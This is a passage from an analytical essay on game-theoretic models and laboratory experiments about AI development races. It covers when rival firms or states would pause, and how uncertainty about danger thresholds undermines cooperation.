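In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can drop out, and a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. The model can therefore explain why racing teams become careless, but it cannot show whether they would agree to stop. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster if it arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

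### Four situations for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one more capable than the other, that each choose whether to race or pause. Pausing means developing as safely as possible, so one state still wins even if both pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses has no risk of causing one but develops more slowly. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and both states lose *C* if a disaster happens. In a winner-takes-all race, losing without a disaster is worth 0.

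The model has four possible situations. In "Preemption", both states race, and neither would gain by stopping alone. In "Trust", a joint race and a joint pause are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause out of self-interest. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses while the weaker one races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The paper's formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that it illustrates. The states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. The thresholds change if one state has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races.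 Above 3.6, both pause. A large lead can therefore make restraint easier for the leader and harder for its rival.

A smaller prize also favours restraint. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, equal states enter Trust when *C* reaches 0.8 and Safe Harmony when it reaches 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret the uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one state always wins in their formulas, so the uncertainty measures how little a lead or a burst of speed affects the result.

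The results depend heavily on the 15% risk, so the next table applies the same formulas to equal states at other levels of risk. Between the two values of *C*, either a joint race or a joint pause is stable.

| Risk if the winner raced | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| **15%** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **30%** | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a joint pause possible at a lower *C* but also more dependent on trust, because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. A state that accepts a 30% risk gets twice the boost of one that accepts 15%, and a rival that pauses has little chance of beating it. In reality, a developer might take a large risk for a small gain in speed, or the reverse.

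The paper's 15% figure comes from surveys of experts. In one of them, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while typical estimates for extinction itself are around 5%. These surveys cover the danger of advanced AI in general and do not separate out the part that comes from racing, which is the input the model requires.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see a higher *C*, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. A government gives up little by signing such a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of how much power it would give up to avoid a disaster.

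### An experimental race

In all these models, the players calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were paid to race in pairs, each playing a technology company. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

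The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the treatment's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe. In the 60% treatment, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them.

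Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both treatments, and 64% of the time in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later.

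The size of the prize may explain why so many people took the risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize, and their average earnings rise to 103 units under the 60% maximum and 99 under the 90% maximum. But if both always choose Unsafe, they average only 27 units each under the 60% maximum and 7 under the 90% maximum. Under the 10% maximum they average 61, slightly more than the 59 they would earn by always choosing Safe.

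After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how choices changed during the race. In their main analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the type of regression they had planned, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers warn that all these results are only associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

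The researchers also built a computer model in which strategies spread if they earn more. When the maximum private risk is 10%, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start Safe and then copy. A severe enough private risk can therefore favour players who cooperate as long as their rival does.

Unlike the dangers discussed so far, the risk in the experiment was private. A setback hurt only the winner, and a losing player kept its earnings however recklessly it had played. In the model with *W* and *D*, a disaster hits both sides. Shared risk might make people more careful, since losing the race would not protect them from a disaster, or less careful, since a rival could ruin them whatever they did. The results are therefore better evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking when the risk is private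 than that they would do so when everyone's survival is at stake.

### How few people would have to agree

The simple case of two rivals may be closer to reality than it seems. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions the common belief that an agreement to stop building more dangerous AI is almost impossibly hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all warned about the danger. Grace asks what would prevent a pause if these four talked and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and persuasive, and she suspects they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to check compliance. Those people include China's leader, and she asks whether anyone has seriously tried to find out what he would accept.

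Olson's point about small groups supports Grace, but in a prisoner's dilemma even four or five people would need a way to punish cheating. Chief executives also have less freedom than her questions imply, because most depend on boards and investors who could replace them for giving up the race.

Grace also argues, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. Above the crossover, this is true of a developer whose rivals have paused, because it would be worse off racing alone.

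The main reply is that if one side pauses, its rival could secretly build the technology first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of this argument from Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and each holds back because the other could retaliate. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. If a rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it, the side that paused has already lost and cannot retaliate. He concludes that a pause makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in 2024 that a lead of a few months could become permanent and that the temptation to break out of any treaty would make it unstable.

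Ash's 50% figure holds only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. With *D* at nine times *W* and a 20% risk of disaster, pausing is better as long as the chance that the rival is secretly racing is below 56%. Secrecy is a much more serious problem near the crossover. At a 12% risk of disaster, a 19% chance of a secret project is enough to make racing better.

A breakout is also more dangerous when losing is worse. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a side facing a 20% risk of disaster could tolerate only a 38% chance that its rival would cheat, instead of 56%. Inspections could lower that chance, but inspectors would have to find a secret project before it succeeded, because the side that had paused could not catch up afterwards.

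## How long rivals continue before they stop

A developer can keep racing for another year, watch its rivals and stop later. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every other company would pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote him and ask how far two firms with that preference would go before they stopped.

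### A floor and a ceiling

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning money from what they have built. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

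Suppose one firm has already stopped. Another month of work would raise all of the other firm's future profits by some percentage, but it might also wipe them out. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the risk. In symbols, let *G*(*t*, *s*) be the proportional gain in profit, per year of further work, for a firm that has worked for *t* years while its rival has worked for *s*. Let λ(*t*) be the hazard rate. The firm stops once

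*G*(*t*, *s*) ≤ λ(*t*).

This rule sets limits on how far the technology goes. The floor is the point where a monopolist (a firm whose rival never started) would stop, given by *G*(*t*, 0) = λ(*t*). Competing firms take the technology at least this far because the model assumes that a more advanced rival never makes further progress less valuable.

The ceiling is the point where *G*(*t*, *t*) = λ(*t*). A firm would stop there if it were level with its rival and assumed that the rival would make no more progress. Such a firm overestimates what it would gain by continuing, because a real rival would keep working and take back some of the gains.

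One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these points can be. In it, a firm that is a year ahead takes 73% of the market, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40% a year. The first row of the table gives the best stopping point for the two firms if they could decide together.

| Stopping point | Years of work | Hazard rate by then | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
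| **Best for both firms** | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| **Floor** | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| **Ceiling** | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

When the firms are level, a firm's own work raises its profit by 30% a year by improving its product and by another 50% a year by winning customers from its rival. The rival's work takes the same 50% back, so together they gain only 30% a year. They would jointly do best to stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3, but each has an incentive to continue until it reaches 0.8. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms continue to the ceiling. If market share depended more heavily on being ahead, one firm would stop first, and the other would continue alone and stop somewhat short of the ceiling.

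The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma between the first row and the last, and in a stag hunt beyond the ceiling.

### Why visible stops end the race

In this model, neither firm passes the ceiling if each sees immediately when the other stops, even though players often fail to reach the better outcome of a stag hunt. The proof works backwards from the case where only one firm is still working when the technology reaches the ceiling. Its rival is no longer advancing, so continuing is not worth the risk and the remaining firm stops.

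If both firms are still working at the ceiling, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop at once. A firm that continues can at best be as well off as one whose rival has already stopped, and even that firm would rather stop. Both therefore stop. The same argument applies to any number of firms, because each firm that stops leaves one fewer at work, until the last has no reason to continue.

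This reasoning needs the danger to end when the work ends. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then lives with the existing hazard whatever it does, so it weighs its gain only against the increase in hazard. The stopping rule becomes

*G*(*t*, *t*) ≤ λ′(*t*)/(*r* + λ(*t*)),

where λ′ is the yearly increase in the hazard rate and *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. In the example, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, while the left-hand side stays at 0.8, so the ceiling disappears. The two firms together would still do best to stop after about a year.

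Under this rule, a severe danger that is no longer rising does nothing to stop the race. A higher level of danger even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have little to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm that stops may have to wait for its rival to find out. Meanwhile, the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this wait as a random delay that averages 1/ω years, so a higher ω means faster detection.

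The example starts beyond the ceiling, with a hazard rate of 1 a year. Each year of a firm's own work raises its profit by 50%, each year of its rival's work lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. If both firms stop together, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.2 years' worth, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.7.

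If the rival will stop as soon as it hears the news, stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the news takes less than 15 years on average to reach the rival. With a longer average delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. The limit is this long because the hazard rate of 1 is extremely high. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit would be 7 years.

Even with faster news, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains ground before it learns that its rival has stopped. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. With an average delay of one month, stopping second is worth 9.6 and stopping first is worth 9.1. But another month of racing by both firms lowers the value to each by about 0.6, so neither can gain by holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected distance past the ceiling shrinks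 roughly in proportion to the delay.

### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will continue whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and assume that each firm believes with probability *p* that the other is rational. Two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out.

When firms can detect sooner that a rival has stopped, it is easier for one to stop first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it is harder for them to stop together on an agreed date, because each can keep working until it has proof that the other has stopped, and waiting for that proof is less risky when it would arrive sooner.

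In symbols, let *J* be the value of stopping together, *R* the value of racing forever, and *A* the value of stopping alone beside a rival that never stops. Let *F* be the value of stopping first when the rival is rational, and *W* the value of waiting for proof when the rival has already stopped. Stopping together is worthwhile if

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (*R* − *A*)/(*J* − *W*),

and stopping first is worthwhile if

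*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (*R* − *A*)/(*F* − *R*).

Faster detection raises both *W* and *F*, which raises the first threshold and lowers the second.

When detection is fairly slow, these thresholds divide trust into three ranges. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, a firm that expected its rival to keep racing would gain by stopping first, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The next table gives the boundaries for the example with a hazard rate of 1.

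| Average delay | Rational firms can stop if *p* is above | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 7% | 30% |
| **2 years** | 9% | 17% |
| **1 year** | 11% | 11% |
| **6 months** | 8% | 8% |
| **1 month** | 5% | 5% |

The middle column rises before it falls, so more transparency can do harm at first. Two firms that each give the other a little over an 8% chance of being rational can stop together if the delay is 4 years. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 1 or 2 years, they can only race. At 6 months or less, one of them can stop first.

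The harm hardly matters in this example. It arises only when *p* is between about 7% and 12%, and disaster is certain unless both firms are rational. When *p* is 8%, the chance that both are rational is below 1%. The harm matters more when the technology is less dangerous. With a hazard rate of 0.6, it arises when *p* is between 34% and 42%, and the chance that both firms are rational is between 12% and 18%.

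### Choosing a speed

Real developers can slow down without stopping, and they can speed up again later. Fudenberg and Koh allow for both in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety measures improve at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. Let *D* be the distance by which the frontier, the more advanced firm's technology, is ahead of safety. The hazard rate is

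λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0,

λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0.

Here λ₀ is the danger that appears as soon as the technology gets ahead of safety. φ starts at zero and may grow with the distance between them, but never at an increasing rate. Being ahead of safety is itself dangerous, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "state risk", whereas the main model in *Racing to Ruin* has only transition risk.

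A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. One is racing, in which a firm always goes at full speed.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may race for a while before it pauses to let its rival or safety catch up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the safety line and move at speed *g* if they are on it. They pause if they are slightly above the line but race if they are far above it, because waiting for safety would take too long.

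Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the safety line. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes, and the value is 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λₑ). The effective hazard, λₑ, is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the true, possibly rising, hazard. Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which means

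λₑ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, racing adds 0.1 a year to growth, so both firms prefer pacing when the effective hazard is above 0.1. With a discount rate of 30%, the effective hazard is 0.1 if the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by about 0.027 with each year of racing.

A firm whose rival always races faces a different comparison. If it slows down to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, and its rival's progress hurts it either way. This gives a second cut-off and three regions:

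- If λₑ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If (1 − *g*)(α − β) ≤ λₑ ≤ (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λₑ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α at 0.5, β at 0.3, *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 30%, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.25. The table gives each firm's payoff in years of current profit.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
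|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| **0.15** | 5 | 4 | Either |
| **0.30** | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing |

In the first row, both firms are better off racing, so their race is not a collective action failure between them, even if it is bad for other people. In the second row, the race can be a collective action failure, because the firms may be stuck in a race that both would like to leave.

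The model has no equivalent of the long period in *Racing to Ruin* when both firms want to stop but each would lose too much by doing so. Unlike in that paper, a firm in the model can speed up again after slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm threatens to race forever after any departure from pacing, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to racing. This result assumes that the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − *g*)α and that each firm can see the other's progress.

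### Slowing down alone, or too late

The threat sustains pacing, but it does not end a race already under way. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the safety line with a small lead, and the effective hazard is 0.9, between cut-offs of 0.5 and 1. The leader slows to the speed of safety until its rival draws level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again and ends up with 0.340 times its current yearly profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

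If the rival had slowed down after catching up, the leader would have had 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 17%. At an effective hazard of 0.8, that chance would have to be above 46%. At 0.7, the leader would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, because keeping its lead would be worth slightly more than safety.

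The firms can also get so far above the safety line that they would no longer choose to pause. This example uses the row with a hazard of 0.15 in the table above and assumes that the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the line. Two level firms already above the line would pause for up to a year to let safety catch up. If that took longer, both would prefer to keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth while still exposed to the danger.

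Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the technology can, because racing firms then go only slightly past the safety line.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally that outsiders have not seen. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of *L* years between building a capability and deploying it. The capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the firm's rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races for *L* years can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond.

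Racing is an equilibrium however short the lag is. Pacing is impossible below the lower cut-off, and possible with any lag once the effective hazard reaches the upper one. Between the two cut-offs, if the hazard rate always stays below the upper one, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the values in the table and a constant hazard above the safety line, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 4 months at a hazard of 0.11, 1.8 years at 0.15 and 4.6 years at 0.2. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger only just justifies pacing.

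Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams tend to take more risk when they know each other's capabilities, which seems to conflict with this. But in their model, each team chooses a safety level only once, so it cannot use what it learns to respond if a rival speeds up.

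The lag model also assumes that a firm's system cannot cause a disaster before the firm deploys it. If it could, secret racing would be more dangerous for the firm and everyone else, and so less tempting.

### What the models leave out

The two papers disagree about more than whether a firm can change its mind.

| | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|
| **What a firm chooses** | When to stop permanently | Its speed at every moment |
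| **Source of danger** | Advancing the technology | Being ahead of safety |
| **Effect of a joint stop** | Danger ends immediately | Danger ends when safety catches up |
| **What a rival may not see** | That a firm has stopped | That a firm has secretly sped up |

Which paper fits AI better depends partly on the source of the danger. *Racing to Ruin* is closer if the danger comes from crossing an unknown threshold during development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is closer if existing systems are already more capable than safety measures can handle. In that case, rivals who stopped would still have to wait for safety measures to catch up. The wait would be open-ended if safety research slowed down along with everything else, but assuming a fixed *g* rules out that possibility.

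In both papers, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society. Leaving out that harm matters most where both firms prefer to race. At a constant hazard of 0.05, the two firms together gain 3.3 times one firm's current yearly profit by racing instead of pacing. If a disaster cost outsiders more than about 23 times that profit, the expected harm to them, discounted at the same 30%, would exceed the firms' gain.

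Both papers also assume that the firms know the hazard function and agree on it. If one firm believed the effective hazard was 0.05 and its rival believed it was 0.3, the first would race because it expected to gain. The rival could not easily distinguish it from a "crazy" firm that would never stop.

Finally, the argument from visible stops applies to any number of firms, but the results about delay, trust and hidden progress cover only two. More firms would probably make trust harder, since a single firm that never stops is enough to cause a disaster. If each firm has a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all of them are rational is 81% with two firms and 35% with ten.

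Neither paper considers firms that can learn about the danger by watching what happens to a rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) does, and finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially if their technologies are similar. It can also lead them to wait too long, each hoping that the other will deploy first and reveal how dangerous the technology is.

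## Not knowing where the danger begins

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how the danger grows as their technology advances. Real developers do not, and they may have little idea where the danger threshold is (the level of development or use beyond which severe harm occurs or becomes likely). Economists have studied this problem mainly for climate change, since warming past some unknown point could make the polar ice sheets collapse. In their experiments, groups usually avoid a threshold if they know where it is, and usually cross it if its position is very uncertain.

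### One step too far

Suppose ten firms are developing the same technology. Each further step earns 1 for the firm that takes it, and a disaster would cost every firm 15. If everyone knows that the next step will cause the disaster, no matter who takes it, a firm that takes it gains 1 and loses 15. Each firm therefore stops out of self-interest, even without fines.

The firms are still in a stag hunt, because if a firm is sure a rival will cross the threshold anyway, it loses nothing extra by taking another step itself.

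If the firms know only that the threshold is somewhere in the next *R* steps, with every position equally likely, the next step has a 1/*R* chance of causing the disaster. The expected loss from that step is 15/*R* for the firm that takes it and 150/*R* for the ten firms together.

| Possible positions (*R*) | Chance of disaster from the next step | Average loss to the firm | Average loss to all ten | What a firm does |
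|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 15 | 150 | Stops |
| **10** | 10% | 1.5 | 15 | Stops |
| **30** | 3.3% | 0.5 | 5 | Continues |
| **200** | 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.75 | Continues |

If the danger could begin at any of 30 positions, a firm that takes the next step gains 1 and loses 0.5 on average. The firm therefore takes the step, although the ten firms together lose an average of 5, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With 200 positions, even a social planner would take the step, so continuing is not a collective action failure. In general, a firm holds back if it would lose more from a disaster than it would gain by crossing the whole uncertain range.

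Each safe step narrows the range of points where the danger could begin. Firms that started with 30 possible points, and could see at once whether each step had been safe, would stop after 15 steps, because the next step would carry a 1 in 15 chance of disaster. But at the outset, they would face a 50% chance of disaster within those 15 steps.

Uncertainty about the size of the harm matters much less than uncertainty about where the threshold is. If the disaster were equally likely to cost each firm 5 or 25, a firm at a known threshold would still lose 15 on average by taking a step worth 1. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared the two kinds of uncertainty in the laboratory. Groups that knew where the threshold was almost always avoided crossing it, even when they did not know how much damage that would do. When they did not know where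 it was, cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why governments agree on the goal of avoiding a climate catastrophe and then act as if they were unaware of the risk.

### A dividing line in the laboratory

If this theory is right, cooperation should fail quite suddenly once the uncertain range passes a certain width. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction on 500 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips, representing cuts in emissions, to reach a threshold. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every player lost €15.

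An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of width *R*, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. Buying it pays only if *R* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

Uncertainty about the threshold tempts players to buy too few chips. The amounts below exclude a separate €20 that each player has and can't spend on chips. If the group knows it needs 150 chips and everyone buys 15, each player ends with €12.50. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips while the others buy 15 makes the group fail and ends with €2.25. If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, the group is safe only if everyone buys all 20 chips, which leaves each player with €10. A player who buys only the cheap chips while the others buy all 20 ends with €18 on average, but if all ten players buy only the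 cheap ones, each ends with only the separate €20.

Ten groups played each version of the game. The second column of the table shows how much the chip that takes the group to the top of the range is worth to a player.

| Threshold | Value of the last chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145–155** | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
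| **140–160** | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| **135–165** | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| **100–200** | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three versions with wider ranges, almost every group was certain to fail, and the best one cut its risk by only 7%. With so few groups, the drop from eight successes to four could be chance, but the difference between the two narrowest versions and the three widest is far too large to be chance. The players were less selfish than the theory predicts. Many bought the ten cheap chips even when the range was wide, where the theory predicts they would buy nothing.

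Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, and neither was binding. When the range was narrow, proposals, pledges and purchases all stayed close to the number that would guarantee safety. When it was wide, proposals and pledges fell further and further below that number, and purchases often fell short of the pledges. In a questionnaire afterwards, players in the narrow versions mostly said they had pledged what they meant to buy, while those in the wide versions mostly said they had used their proposals and pledges to get others to buy more. Aumann feared that players in a stag hunt would use promises this way, but here they did so mainly when uncertainty had turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

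### When nobody knows the odds

The students in this experiment knew that every position in the range was equally likely, but people who face a new danger rarely know the probabilities. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) examines what happens when players don't know them either, a condition economists call ambiguity.

In one experiment, 300 students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total was below a threshold at the end, every member lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only the odds of each of 13 possible thresholds from €0 to €240.

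To create real ambiguity, the researchers needed odds that even they did not know. In one version, they sent a student to another room to distribute 50 balls among the 13 amounts in any way, without telling the student what the balls were for. One of those balls, drawn later, determined the threshold.

Every group that knew the threshold reached it. Groups that did not know it generally contributed less, and groups that did not know the odds made especially small and erratic contributions. Groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to pay and to share the cost fairly.

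Part of the drop in contributions makes sense even for a perfectly united group. When all 13 amounts are equally likely, a group maximises its expected earnings by paying in €100, which leaves a 54% chance of disaster. Paying more would reduce that risk but leave less money to protect. A group that pays in €100 can expect to earn about €72, compared with €120 when it knows the threshold and pays exactly enough. Not knowing the threshold therefore lowers expected earnings even without free-riding, and a group that crosses it may just have been unlucky.

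Uncertainty does not always reduce contributions. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which uncertainty raised contributions when the prize for success was large enough. One possible reason is that nobody can be sure the group has already done enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) also report, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage has no threshold.

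### A warning halfway through

If the problem is a wide range, science could help by narrowing it. A system close to a tipping point sometimes shows early-warning signals, such as growing instability. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a signal could help a group that had started without knowing where the tipping point was. They had 240 people at an Australian university play the same ten-round game, with $40 per player.

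Some groups knew throughout that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In two other versions, players began with that same range, but an unexpected announcement before the sixth round narrowed it to $84–156 in one version and $108–132 in the other.

Only the narrower announcement, which put the threshold within 10% of its expected value, increased cooperation and made disaster less likely. Even then, many groups could fail, and Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that warnings may need support from other mechanisms. A group that contributes little in the first half has less time to catch up, and its members have already seen each other hold back.

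Real signals would probably be worse than these announcements, which were always true and came with half the game left. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a real signal may never come, may be a false alarm, or may come too late to act on. They suggest that if the range stays wide and fear of the threshold cannot deter people from crossing it, the parties have to create a penalty of their own, as the treaty that protects the ozone layer did with trade restrictions.

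### From students to states and firms

The participants in all these games were students or other members of a university community, playing anonymously for small sums. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, players earned €13.08 on average. Governments and companies, by contrast, answer to voters, boards and investors, and they deal with each other for years. Hurlstone and colleagues criticise the 2014 experiment for letting players choose only once, when real countries can watch what others do and respond.

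The exact success rates are therefore weak evidence about any treaty or industry. The sudden change between a range of 10 and a range of 20 is more informative, because Barrett and Dannenberg predicted it from the players' incentives before they ran the experiment. Companies and states that face similar incentives have the same reason to free-ride. Hurlstone and colleagues see a parallel in the Paris Agreement on climate change, in which countries pledged less than their common goal requires. But countries could have pledged too little for other reasons, such as the cost of cutting emissions or pressure from voters.

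Larger stakes could make cooperation easier. AI developers who believe a disaster would kill them might hold back under far more uncertainty than a student who could lose €15.

But comparing the harm from a disaster with the gain from crossing the whole range assumes that each step brings an equal gain, which may not be true in a race. If going a twentieth of the way across the range were enough to win, a firm could win the whole prize with a 5% risk of disaster. That is below the 10% crossover in Ikaxas's example, so racing alone would be worth the risk.

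Players in these games could also buy extra chips to make up for someone else's shortfall, whereas AI developers who stop may be unable to make up for one that continues.

### Choosing a line when nature supplies none

People who cannot find the real threshold can still agree on a line to treat as the threshold. Many lines would do, so they have to coordinate on the same one. Cullity's two friends missed each other because they went to different cathedrals, and they would have met in a town with only one. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. People choose it because each expects the others to, even if it has no other merit.

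The 2°C limit on global warming has worked partly in this way. Governments adopted it in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord as the scientific view of where danger begins, although Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists had no agreed view. Within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement mentions both numbers. A round number is easy to agree on, but it is also easy to replace with another if nothing else supports it.

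AI has few obvious stopping points. Stopping now is a simple rule, but it favors whichever company is ahead at the time. Another possible stopping point is when AI begins to improve itself without human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to avoid that, but AI systems take over research tasks gradually, so companies could disagree about whether this had begun. Any precise limit on ability looks arbitrary, because a model just above it is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. Companies also have a stake in where the limit is set, since a leader close to it would soon have to stop while others caught up.

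An agreed line also lacks the deterrent of a natural threshold, which is the disaster that follows from crossing it. Crossing an agreed line has no consequences unless the other parties notice and respond, so all of them need a way to measure whether someone has crossed it.

### OpenAI's proposed gauge

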